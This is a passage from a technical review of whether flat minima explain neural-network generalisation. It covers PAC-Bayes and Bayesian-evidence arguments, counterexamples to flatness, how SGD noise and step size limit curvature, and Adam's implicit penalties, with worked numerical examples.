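test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)].

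With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a description of 1,000 bits guarantees a gap of at most 0.083. Above about 144,000 bits, the permitted gap exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. To stay below that limit, a network with a million weights could use only about 0.14 bits per weight. The logic is sound, but saving three bits on some of the weights does not bring a large network near a useful guarantee.

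A cleverer code does better. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, draws on the "bits back" argument, in which the sender picks the weights at random from a distribution q around the minimum. Sending weights w in a code based on a prior distribution p costs −log p(w). The receiver can work out which random bits the sender used to pick w, and those bits, −log q(w) of them, can carry another message. The net cost of the weights is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), and the whole message has length

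E_q[summed training loss] + KL(q‖p).

At a flat minimum, q can be broad, and therefore closer to p, without raising the loss much.

### Bayesian evidence

With the best possible q, this message length equals the negative log of the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that the model gives to the training labels when its weights are drawn from the prior. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for each weight, and let C(w) be the summed training loss plus the prior's penalty ½λ|w|². Near a minimum w*, C is roughly quadratic, and its curvatures λᵢ are the eigenvalues of its Hessian.

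In each direction, the prior density contributes a factor √(λ/2π), and the area under the bell curve exp(−½λᵢu²) is √(2π/λᵢ). Their product is √(λ/λᵢ), so the part of the evidence that comes from this minimum is given by

−ln(evidence) ≈ C(w*) + ½ Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ).

For example, a model with two weights and a prior precision of 1 might have two minima with equal C. If the eigenvalues are (100, 1) at one minimum and (4, 1) at the other, the penalties are ½ ln 100 ≈ 2.30 and ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69. The difference is 1.61, and e^1.61 ≈ 5, so the flatter minimum has five times the evidence. The second direction adds nothing to either penalty, because its eigenvalue of 1 comes entirely from the prior. The same is true of most directions in a network with far more weights than examples.

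A ratio of 5 is easily cancelled. C is a sum over the training set, so with 50,000 examples, an average loss just 0.00003 lower at the sharper minimum is enough to cancel it. A squared weight norm smaller by 3.2 at that minimum would also be enough.

The evidence is connected with prediction on new data. It is the probability of all the labels, which equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so each label is predicted before it is seen. But these predictions average over all the weights that remain plausible, while a trained network uses one setting, and the early predictions rest on very few examples. For two minima of the same network, the ratio means that, if the prior is right, the weights are five times as likely to lie around the flatter one. There is little reason to believe that a Gaussian prior is right for a deep network.

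### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") also use a prior, but they hold even if it is a poor one. Fix a distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and use a loss that lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution Q over weights satisfies

E_Q[test loss] ≤ E_Q[training loss] + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)}.

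To bring in flatness, let Q be the trained weights w* plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² on each weight, and let P be the same noise centred on zero. Then

E_Q[training loss] ≈ L(w*) + ½σ² tr(H), and KL(Q‖P) = |w*|²/(2σ²).

Flatness, measured by the trace, lowers the first term. At a given σ, the KL term depends only on the size of the weights, so flatness does not affect it.

Flatness can still help indirectly by allowing more noise. The table shows the bound for 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05, a squared weight norm of 100 and zero training loss at w*.

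| Trace | Noise σ | Training-loss term | KL term (with square root) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The sharper minimum does best with σ = 0.1 and the flatter one with σ = 0.2. Choosing between two values of σ after training adds only ln 2 inside the square root.

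The bound applies to randomly perturbed weights, not to w* itself. It is only an upper limit, so a sharp minimum with a poor bound may still generalise well. Takeishi proves a variant that replaces the average training loss with the highest within a fixed distance and includes a complexity term that grows with the squared weight norm. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, point out that bounds of this kind depend on the number of weights and may be vacuous. Noise of size σ on each of p weights has a total length of about σ√p, so keeping it within a radius ρ requires σ to be about ρ/√p. The KL term is then p|w*|²/(2ρ²), which for a million weights is usually far larger than N.

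### From weights to inputs

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) connects changes in the weights to changes in the data more directly. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, so the output depends on x only through the product W₁x. A small change in the input therefore has the same effect as some small change in the first-layer weights.

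Let u be the gradient of the output f with respect to W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is uxᵀ, which has size |u||x|. The gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀu, which has size at most ‖W₁‖|u|, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which W₁ can stretch a vector. Hence

|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W₁‖/|x|) · |∇_{W₁}f|.

At a perfect fit under squared-error loss, the trace of the Hessian is the average of |∇_W f|² over the training examples, with the gradient taken over all the weights. Putting these together gives

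average |∇ₓf|² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min|xᵢ|²) · tr(H).

If ‖W₁‖ = 2, the inputs have length 10 and the trace is 25, the right-hand side is 1. Moving a training input by 0.1 then typically changes the prediction by at most about 0.1.

The factor ‖W₁‖ could undermine this, because in many networks the first layer can be enlarged and the next shrunk without changing the function. Ma and Ying measured it in a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing. It rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 steps and was 2.27 after 50,000. Sensitivity to weights and sensitivity to inputs were also strongly correlated across networks trained with different batch sizes and learning rates.

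To get from low sensitivity to inputs to generalisation, Ma and Ying assume that nearly every test input lies within a small distance of some training input, that the true function changes slowly, and that the network's weight gradients do not grow abruptly near the solution. The network and the true function then agree at the training input, and neither can change much between it and the test input, so they are also close at the test input. The assumption about distance is the demanding one, because in D dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest training example requires roughly 2ᴰ times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many for D = 10. The argument therefore suits data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

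Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, rebuilds the argument with a measure of flatness that treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point, so flatness no longer depends on which version is used. The inequality still contains the size of the first layer, now taken from one chosen version, and the step to generalisation still requires test inputs to lie close to training inputs.

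### One input dimension, and the effect of confidence

The clearest guarantee is for networks that take a single number as input. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error on noisy labels. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so the fitted function is made of straight pieces. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where λmax is at most 2/η. Solutions this flat can bend only a limited amount in total, and following noisy labels takes many sharp bends. The paper proves that at typical learning rates these solutions cannot fit the noise exactly, and that their generalisation gap shrinks to zero inside the range of the data as the number of examples grows.

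This guarantee breaks down under the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take n equally spaced inputs with any labels at all, even random ones. They construct a network that gives every training label a score of γ in its favour and has

λmax ≤ O((n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)).

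For 100 inputs and a score of 20, the expression in brackets is about 0.0004. It goes to zero as the score rises because the loss on a single example has curvature p(1 − p) with respect to the score, where p is the predicted probability. The loss around a very confident network is therefore flat, whether or not the network has learned anything.

Flatness still limits how much the learned function bends where its predictions are uncertain. Qiao and Wang prove a near-optimal error rate, of order n^(−2/5), on an interval between the leftmost and rightmost inputs with uncertain labels. The theorem requires flatness, bounded scores, a fit on that interval at least as good as the true function's, and a network whose error already tends to zero, however slowly, as data accumulate. The last condition holds, for example, if the weight norm grows more slowly than n. In their simulations, gradient descent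 with a constant learning rate did not end at the pathological solutions, especially with many examples. But the theorem means low curvature is poor evidence that a classifier trained with cross-entropy generalises, unless the classifier's confidence is also low.

### More input dimensions

Squared error does not level off, but the guarantee still weakens as the number of input dimensions grows. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, consider two-layer ReLU networks with λmax ≤ 2/η and inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball. They prove that the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, and that in the worst case it shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)). Networks with small weights have a guarantee of about N^(−1/4) in any dimension.

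For d = 99, the worst-case rate is N^(−1/50), so halving the gap takes at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as much data. If the weights are small, 16 times as much data is enough. The slow rate applies to the worst network in the flat set, and gradient descent won't necessarily find it.

Flat networks can fail this way because some of their neurons rarely switch on. The Hessian is an average over the training set, so a neuron that switches on for only a few examples adds little to it, even if the neuron's weights are large. A high-dimensional ball has a huge number of separate caps near its surface, and a neuron can switch on for inputs in only one of them. Liang and colleagues call this "neural shattering".

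They also looked for shattering in networks trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of 10 inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9, λmax hovered around 2/η ≈ 2.2 and each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the data. The mean squared error was about 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, which penalises large weights, the error was about 0.055. The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of either. Still, the first run shows that shattering can arise in ordinary gradient descent, not only in constructed examples.

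The generalisation gap depends on the shape of the data as well as its dimension. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove that if the data lie in a few m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about N^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the larger space. But if the data lie on the surface of a sphere, a network can fit any labels perfectly and still satisfy λmax ≤ 2/η. This is because a hyperplane can separate any point on a sphere from all the others, so each training example can have its own neuron, whereas points deep inside a ball can't be separated this way.

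### Equally flat, but only one has learned the rule

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, gives an example in which the inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. One two-layer ReLU network memorises the training set with a neuron for each example that responds only to that exact string, so the network outputs 0 for every new string. Another network has only four neurons, one for each combination of the first two values, and gets every string right. Both fit the training set perfectly, and at the same weight scale r both have a Hessian trace of r² + (d + 1)/r².

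With d = 10, r = 1 and 500 of the 1,024 possible strings used for training, both networks have a trace of 12. By λmax, the memorising network is much flatter, at 12/500 = 0.024 against about 1, because its curvature is spread evenly over 500 separate neurons. The squared norm of the weights does distinguish the networks, at 46,000 for the memorising network and 16 for the other. In the PAC-Bayes bound, this difference appears in the KL term, which flatness does not affect.

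Ma and Ying's argument does not work here either, because a string's nearest neighbours differ from it in one value, and changing the first or second value flips the label. Harwani also reports that small transformers trained on modular addition with sharpness-aware minimisation alone reached flatter solutions but kept memorising, while weight decay led to generalisation.

### A convex counterexample

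Flatness can fail even without a neural network. Schliserman and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, study stochastic convex optimisation, in which the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights. They use a very strict definition of flatness: the training loss must be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum. Each example z is a random string of 2ⁿ zeros and ones, where n is the number of training examples. There is one weight per position, plus an extra weight w₀, and the weight vector has length at most 1. The loss is

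½ · max(0, √(Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + w₀²) − ρ)².

With so many positions, the chance that at least one of them is zero in all n training examples is better than even. A model with a weight of 1 on that position and 0 on all the others has zero training loss. The loss stays zero when the weights move by a distance of up to ρ, so the minimum is flat. But that position is 1 in half of new examples, and the loss on those is ½(1 − ρ)². For ρ = ½, the average loss on new data is 1/16, however large n is.

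If instead w₀ = ρ and every other weight is 0, the training loss is again zero. This minimum is sharp, because increasing w₀ by any amount t raises the loss by ½t². Yet it has zero loss on every possible example, while the flat minimum does not improve with more data.

The number of weights the construction needs grows exponentially with the number of examples, and exceeds a billion for 30 examples. The same problem also has flat minima that generalise perfectly, such as the one where every weight is 0. Schliserman and colleagues show that, for some choices of loss and settings, an algorithm designed to find flat minima can still end at one that generalises poorly. The theorem proves that flat minima do not always generalise, but it does not establish how often they fail in practice.

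### The flattest fits

The most favourable recent theorem covers only the flattest perfect fits. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) study multi-index data, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions. The inputs are Gaussian, the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions, and the networks have two layers with ReLU-like or quadratic units. A fit counts as "flattest" if its Hessian trace is within a constant factor of the lowest among all perfect fits.

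For general multi-index data, they prove only that bad fits whose first-layer weights are nearly perpendicular to the directions that matter cannot be among the flattest. With ReLU units, the trace for these fits is at least about √n times the theoretical minimum, or 100 times for 10,000 examples, and rescaling the layers cannot remove the difference. Other bad fits might still be among the flattest.

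They prove that all the flattest fits generalise only when the label is a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input. A network of the same kind must also be able to represent that sum almost exactly, and the labels must have almost no noise. With 10,000 examples and 20,000 neurons, the standard deviation of the noise would have to be below roughly 0.00007 for a signal of size about 1. Under these conditions, the flattest fits spread the output evenly over the neurons, so no neuron can have a large weight just to fit a few examples.

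Their experiments, with 100 inputs, 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, partly support this. For sums over five directions, the flattest of the fits they compared generalised with every type of unit they tried. With a single direction and ReLU units, the flattest fit did not generalise. They attribute this to a violated assumption about the first-layer weights. The flattest fit also failed to generalise when the label depended on 50 directions, a case the theorem does not cover. Vardhan and colleagues add that no known training method is guaranteed to reach the flattest fits, except in specific models.

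## How gradient noise favours flat minima

Small-batch training tends to end at flatter minima than large-batch training, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Gradient noise could push the weights out of narrow basins, stop them from settling at sharp minima, act as an implicit penalty on large gradients, or move the weights towards lower curvature among solutions that fit the training data perfectly.

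### Escape from narrow basins

A random push is more likely to carry the weights out of a narrow basin than out of a wide one. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated how the strength of these pushes depends on the training settings. They treat SGD as a continuous random motion down the summed training loss, which is N times the average loss. One step with learning rate η then lasts η/N units of time. The random part of the step has a covariance of η²Σ/B, so covariance builds up at a rate of

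(η²Σ/B) ÷ (η/N) = (ηN/B) Σ

per unit of time. The factor ηN/B is the noise scale. With 50,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.1, it is 50 for a batch of 100 and 1 for a batch of 5,000. Multiplying the learning rate and the batch size by the same number leaves it unchanged, which is another way to arrive at the linear scaling rule of Goyal and colleagues.

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, worked with the average loss and found that the ratio η/B controls the noise, which amounts to the same thing for a fixed training set. They also compared the chances of ending up in two different basins. Suppose the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and training runs long enough to reach equilibrium. The probability of finding the weights at w is then proportional to exp(−L(w)/τ), where the "temperature" τ is ησ²/(2B). (Their own definition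 differs by a constant factor.) For a flat and a sharp minimum, this gives

P(flat)/P(sharp) = √(det H_sharp / det H_flat) · exp[−(L_flat − L_sharp)/τ],

where det H is the product of the curvatures.

For example, a single weight might have a flat minimum of curvature 1 and a sharp minimum of curvature 100, with the loss at the sharp minimum lower by 0.01. The square root of the curvature ratio is 10. At a temperature of 0.002, the exponential is e⁻⁵, so the weight is about 15 times as likely to be at the sharp minimum as at the flat one. Cutting the batch size to a fifth raises the temperature to 0.01. The exponential is then e⁻¹, and the weight is about 3.7 times as likely to be at the flat minimum.

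This argument is less convincing for networks that fit their data perfectly. If both minima have zero loss, the exponential is 1 and the batch size no longer affects the ratio. The noise also disappears at a perfect fit, because the gradient of every example is zero. Jastrzębski and colleagues themselves consider the argument's assumptions too restrictive for practical training, partly because equilibrium can take exponentially long to reach.

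They made a second calculation with noise whose covariance Σ equals the Hessian H. The average loss around a minimum with zero loss is then (η/4B)·tr(H), so if two runs have the same average training loss, the one with the higher η/B must have the lower trace. But without the assumption that Σ = H, the same calculation gives (η/4B)·tr(Σ), which has no curvature term. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, found in numerical tests that the relationship may not hold beyond this special case. Their results support a more general formula in which the Hessian and the gradient covariance are separate factors.

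Smith and Le tested the noise scale on a network with 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. After 10,000 steps at a fixed learning rate, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. Every run took the same number of steps, so a shortage of steps cannot explain why the largest batches did worse. The best batch size rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. In further runs with more images, it also rose in proportion to the size of the training set once the set exceeded about 20,000 images. Both trends fit the formula, but Smith and Le did not measure the curvature of these networks. A penalty on large weights, known as weight decay, also made the gap in test accuracy between large and small batches much smaller, so it can provide at least part of the benefit of the noise.

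Jastrzębski and colleagues measured curvature in VGG-11, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They compared training at a constant learning rate and batch size with schedules that cycled one of the two up and down by a factor of five. The constant schedule ended with a curvature (λmax) of 19.46 and a test accuracy of 88.17%. Cycling the learning rate gave 10.96 and 90.23%, and cycling the batch size gave 9.04 and 90.24%, all at nearly the same training loss. This supports the idea that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters more than either setting alone, up to a point. When they scaled both up together, the results eventually stopped matching, and this happened sooner with a smaller training set. The cycling experiment also leaves open whether flatness caused the higher accuracy.

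### Minima where SGD cannot settle

SGD can move away from a minimum that fits the training data perfectly, even though gradient noise is zero there, if its steps amplify small displacements from that minimum. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) worked out when this happens.

Take full-batch gradient descent on a single weight with loss ½hw². The gradient is hw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The weight approaches the minimum only if

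−1 < 1 − ηh < 1, which means 0 < h < 2/η.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer with each step. At a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and a displacement of 0.001 grows to more than 0.05 in ten steps. With many weights, the same condition applies along each principal direction, so gradient descent can settle only where λmax is at most 2/η.

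For the batch version, suppose that every example's loss is lowest at w = 0, but the curvatures of the individual losses differ, with mean a and standard deviation s. A step on a random batch multiplies w by 1 − ηh_B, where h_B is the average curvature in the batch. When B is much smaller than N, the average of the squared multiplier is

(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B.

Let the learning rate be 0.1, the mean curvature 10 and its standard deviation 12. The first term is then zero, so a full-batch step would land exactly on the minimum. The second term is 1.44/B. With a batch of 1, the mean squared distance from the minimum grows by 44% per step, so the minimum is unstable. With a batch of 16, that distance shrinks to 9% of its previous value at each step, so the weight converges quickly.

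Such a minimum could have a curvature of about 24.4 for 41% of the examples and zero for the rest. A step on a flat example has no effect, while a step on a curved example overshoots and multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −1.44. In a batch of 16, the effects of the two kinds of example mostly average out.

*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size can only lower the largest stable learning rate. It also shows that SGD has the same stability threshold as an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability roughly 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise. In the example above, this gives 1/16 × 1.44 = 0.09 again.

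The average squared multiplier can stay at or below 1 only if neither of its two terms exceeds 1, which requires a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η. A smaller batch therefore lowers the limit on s, the variation in curvature between examples, which Wu, Ma and E call non-uniformity. Their toy problem has two minima with the same average curvature of 2. Both examples have a curvature of 2 at the first minimum, but their curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8 at the second. With a learning rate of 0.7, full-batch training is stable at both minima, but single-example SGD always left the second for the first.

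Wu, Ma and E also trained networks on 1,000 images with squared-error loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch training ended at a λmax of 19.6 on pictures of clothing and 19.8 on CIFAR-10. Both values were just below the limit of 20, although flatter minima existed. Smaller batches led to lower non-uniformity and lower λmax. Non-uniformity and λmax were strongly correlated in every network they tested, but their theory does not explain why.

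They then started SGD from a full-batch solution with a non-uniformity of 45.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 10 for a batch of 1 and 20 for a batch of 4, and SGD left the minimum at both batch sizes. With a batch of 1, test accuracy rose only from 80.04% to 80.73%.

### From uneven curvature to low curvature

Later work showed that, for squared-error loss, the batch size limits curvature itself. The argument is short for a batch of 1. At a perfect fit, example i adds curvature only along the gradient of its own output, aᵢ, and tr(H) is the average of |aᵢ|², as in Ma and Ying's argument. A step on this example turns a small displacement ξ into ξ − ηaᵢ(aᵢ·ξ), which changes its squared length by

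−2η(aᵢ·ξ)² + η²|aᵢ|²(aᵢ·ξ)².

For a stable minimum, assume that the average of this over the examples is never positive. Adding it up over a full set of perpendicular unit displacements gives

−2η·tr(H) + η²·average(|aᵢ|⁴) ≤ 0.

The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so average(|aᵢ|⁴) ≥ tr(H)², and therefore tr(H) ≤ 2/η.

*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that this bound does not depend on the size of the model or the training set. It is much stricter than the full-batch limit because it applies the same maximum to the sum of all the curvatures (the trace) instead of only the largest one. Miyagawa proves a bound of 2B/η for a version of the trace that does not change when the weights are rescaled. With a learning rate of 0.1, this limits the trace to 20 for a batch of 1 and 320 for a batch of 16. Wu,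 Zhang and Su (2022) prove that the square root of the sum of the squared curvatures is at most of order √B/η.

These bounds rule out minima where SGD cannot stay, but they do not imply that SGD reaches the flattest of those that remain. They are also less restrictive with cross-entropy loss, because a network can satisfy them by becoming more confident in its predictions.

The bounds apply at the end of training, but batch size affects curvature earlier too. In full-batch training, λmax often climbs to about 2/η and hovers there, at the edge of stability, whereas in small-batch training it levels off lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the difference. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which λmax exceeds 2/η. Ordinary progress down the loss surface raises λmax, but oscillations in x lower it, so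 the average change in y per step is

η(α − ½βx²),

where α and β are the strengths of the two effects. They balance when the mean of x² is 2α/β.

Each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy), and gradient noise adds η²σ² to the mean of x², where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction. To keep x² steady despite the noise, y has to be negative:

y ≈ −ηβσ²/(4α).

Because σ² is proportional to 1/B, halving the batch size doubles the distance between λmax and the limit above it. For example, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a limit of 200. If λmax settles at 180 with a batch of 64, it should settle at 160 with a batch of 32, if nothing else changes. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agrees quantitatively with measurements on CIFAR-10. According to Andreyev and Beneventano's *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), the average curvature of each batch's loss along that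 batch's own gradient, rather than λmax, reaches 2/η under SGD.

### A hidden penalty on large gradients

Even without noise, gradient descent does not exactly follow the steepest path down the loss surface, because it moves in straight steps of finite length. Following the path continuously for a time η would change the weights by −η∇L + ½η²H∇L, to second order, while one step changes them by −η∇L. A continuous path matches the steps only if it has an extra downhill force of ½ηH∇L. This is the gradient of (η/4)|∇L|², so full-batch gradient descent approximately follows the steepest path on the modified loss

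L(w) + (η/4)·|∇L(w)|².

Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this formula. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended it to SGD that divides the training set into m batches and passes through them in random order. If L_k is the loss on batch k, the average path over an epoch follows

L(w) + (η/4)·(1/m) Σ_k |∇L_k(w)|².

The average squared length of the batch gradients is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the noise. Small batches therefore add a penalty of about (η/4)·tr(Σ)/B, which favours regions where the gradients of individual examples point in similar directions.

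For squared-error loss, this extra penalty depends on curvature. The gradient of one example is its prediction error times the gradient of its output. If all the errors have size r and the full gradient is close to zero, tr(Σ) is about r²·tr(H). With r = 0.1, tr(H) = 100, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 10, the loss is 0.005 and the extra penalty is 0.0025. Doubling tr(H) doubles the penalty. But the penalty shrinks with the errors, so it can affect training only until the network fits the data perfectly.

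Momentum adds further penalties of the same kind. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) gives them as 45η·|∇L|² and about 2.4η·tr(Σ)/B for SGD with a momentum coefficient of 0.9.

### Drift under label noise

Noise in the labels persists at a perfect fit, where ordinary gradient noise disappears. Suppose training adds a fresh random error of variance σ² to each label every time it uses that label. With squared-error loss, an example's gradient at a perfect fit is this error times the gradient of the output. The covariance of the noise is exactly σ²H, so the assumption that noise follows curvature holds here.

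The weights now jitter around the surface of perfect fits. By the earlier calculation of Jastrzębski and colleagues, this jitter costs an average loss of

(ησ²/4B)·tr(H).

Moving along the surface does not change the fit, so the original loss does not oppose a slow drift towards places with a lower trace, where the jitter raises the loss less. Blanc and colleagues (2020) and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) developed the theory of this drift. In *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) summarise a result from this line of work showing that, under suitable assumptions, the final trace is at most of order 1/η if training with label noise converges.

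A small example shows how the drift can help on new data. A model that predicts u²x₁ + v²x₂ + z²x₃ is trained on the inputs (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), both with the label 1. Every perfect fit has u² = 1 and v² = z² = t, for some t ≥ 0. The trace is 4(1 + 2t), so the drift reduces t to zero, and the model then uses only x₁. This is the correct rule if the true label always equals x₁. A fit with t = 1 would predict 3 instead of 1 for the new input (1, 1, 1).

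The theory applies less directly to ordinary training, where the labels stay fixed. Wu, Wang and Fazel note that the penalty for SGD in general also depends on the covariance of its noise.

### Matching small batches without noise

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether full-batch training, which has no gradient noise from random batches, can generalise as well as SGD. If it can, the noise is not essential. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and changed the full-batch recipe in stages, as the table shows.

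| Training recipe | Steps | Training loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 0.52 | 75.42% |
| + ten times as many epochs, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36% |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85% |
| + gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54% |
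| + penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68% |

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, which keeps training stable at a high learning rate. The gradient penalty is the minibatch formula of Smith, Dherin and colleagues, calculated on fixed blocks of 128 images and then of 32. These runs still used random flips and crops of the images. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues trained on a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image. Full-batch training on this set reached 95.11% accuracy, and SGD reached 95.20%.

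About nine tenths of the original 20-point gap closed before the penalty was added. Most of the gap was a problem of optimisation, since the first full-batch run had not come close to fitting its training data. The remaining 1.8 points were a difference in generalisation, because the clipped run had the same training loss as SGD but did worse on validation images. The penalty, together with the higher learning rate that it made useful, removed this difference.

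These results refute the claim that the randomness itself is necessary, at least for this kind of task. They are consistent with the hidden-penalty account, because Geiping and colleagues explicitly added the penalty that small batches should produce on their own. Adding the explicit penalty to SGD raised its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which also fits this account. The results weaken the escape account, because the full-batch runs had no random pushes to move them out of narrow basins.

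The role of flatness is less clear. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions and found that both clipping and the penalty were associated with a flatter surface, but these plots are a much cruder measure of flatness than λmax or the trace. The penalty might also have improved accuracy for reasons unrelated to flatness.

### A single pass over the data

The mechanisms above matter most when a network can fit its training data in many ways. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared training with repeated passes over the same data to training in which each example is new. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of 5 million images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2-small on web text. They also trained an image network on ImageNet for ten epochs with augmentation, to approximate a single pass.

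With repeated passes over the data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then levelled off at a higher loss than small batches. In a single pass, large batches had a lower loss at every step count. They use more data per step, so this does not show that they are more efficient. But if noise led to better solutions, small batches should eventually have overtaken them, as they did with repeated passes.

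Vyas and colleagues also changed the batch size partway through single-pass training. When they switched from small to large batches, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the start, usually with a delay. The noise seems to have slowed training without leading to a different kind of solution. They also found that weight decay can still help in single-pass training, which suggests that regularisation can be useful there.

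### Batch size and Adam's settings

Most of this theory concerns plain SGD, while language models usually train with Adam. β₁ controls Adam's running average of the gradients, and β₂ similarly controls its running average of the squared gradients. Cattaneo and Shigida approximated Adam with a memoryless algorithm and examined the correction terms this required.

In full-batch training, the main correction acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, with the coefficient

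β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

The penalised sum approximates how fast the loss can rise when every weight moves by a small amount, so it measures sharpness. Each fraction in the coefficient is the average age, in steps, of the gradients in one of the running averages. With the common defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the coefficient is 9 − 999 = −990. Because it is negative, full-batch Adam with these settings favours sharper regions.

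Minibatch noise adds terms that can reverse this. Their size depends on the ratio of the batch size to the "simple noise scale", tr(Σ)/|∇L|², which differs from Smith and Le's noise scale. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the theory predicts a switch at a batch size of about twice the simple noise scale. Raising β₂ should favour flatter regions for batches well below that size and sharper ones for batches well above it. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore suggest settings like β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 for small batches, and equal values, such as β₁ = β₂ = 0.9, for large ones. They describe these predictions as directional, because they leave several noise terms out of the derivation and replace the noise level of each weight with a single average.

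Cattaneo and Shigida tested the predictions on a small language model trained repeatedly on the same text until it overfitted. A higher β₂ mostly improved the best validation result with small batches and worsened it with large ones. A model with 280 million parameters showed the same reversal, including in its measured sharpness, when trained in a single pass over about 25 billion tokens. Flatness may still be useful in single-pass training, since they cite evidence that sharper models lose more performance when their weights are later stored at lower precision or trained on new tasks.

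Marek and colleagues also recommend a higher β₂ for small batches, but their reason is that it keeps Adam's running average from becoming erratic. A better validation result at a higher β₂ could therefore come from smoother optimisation, a flatter solution, or both.

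## Curvature and Fisher information early in training

Gradient noise and large learning rates can lower curvature at any stage of training, but several experiments suggest that the first few epochs matter most for test accuracy. Curvature changes quickly in this period, and researchers track it using the eigenvalues of the Hessian or the trace of the Fisher information matrix.

### A few large curvatures and many near zero

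The full list of a matrix's eigenvalues is its spectrum. The Hessian of a network with 28 million weights has about 784 trillion entries, too many to store. But the spectrum can be estimated from products of the Hessian with a vector v, and each product needs only two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / (2ε).

The Lanczos algorithm uses a series of these products to estimate the largest eigenvalues and the distribution of the rest. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied this method to language models with up to 100 billion parameters.

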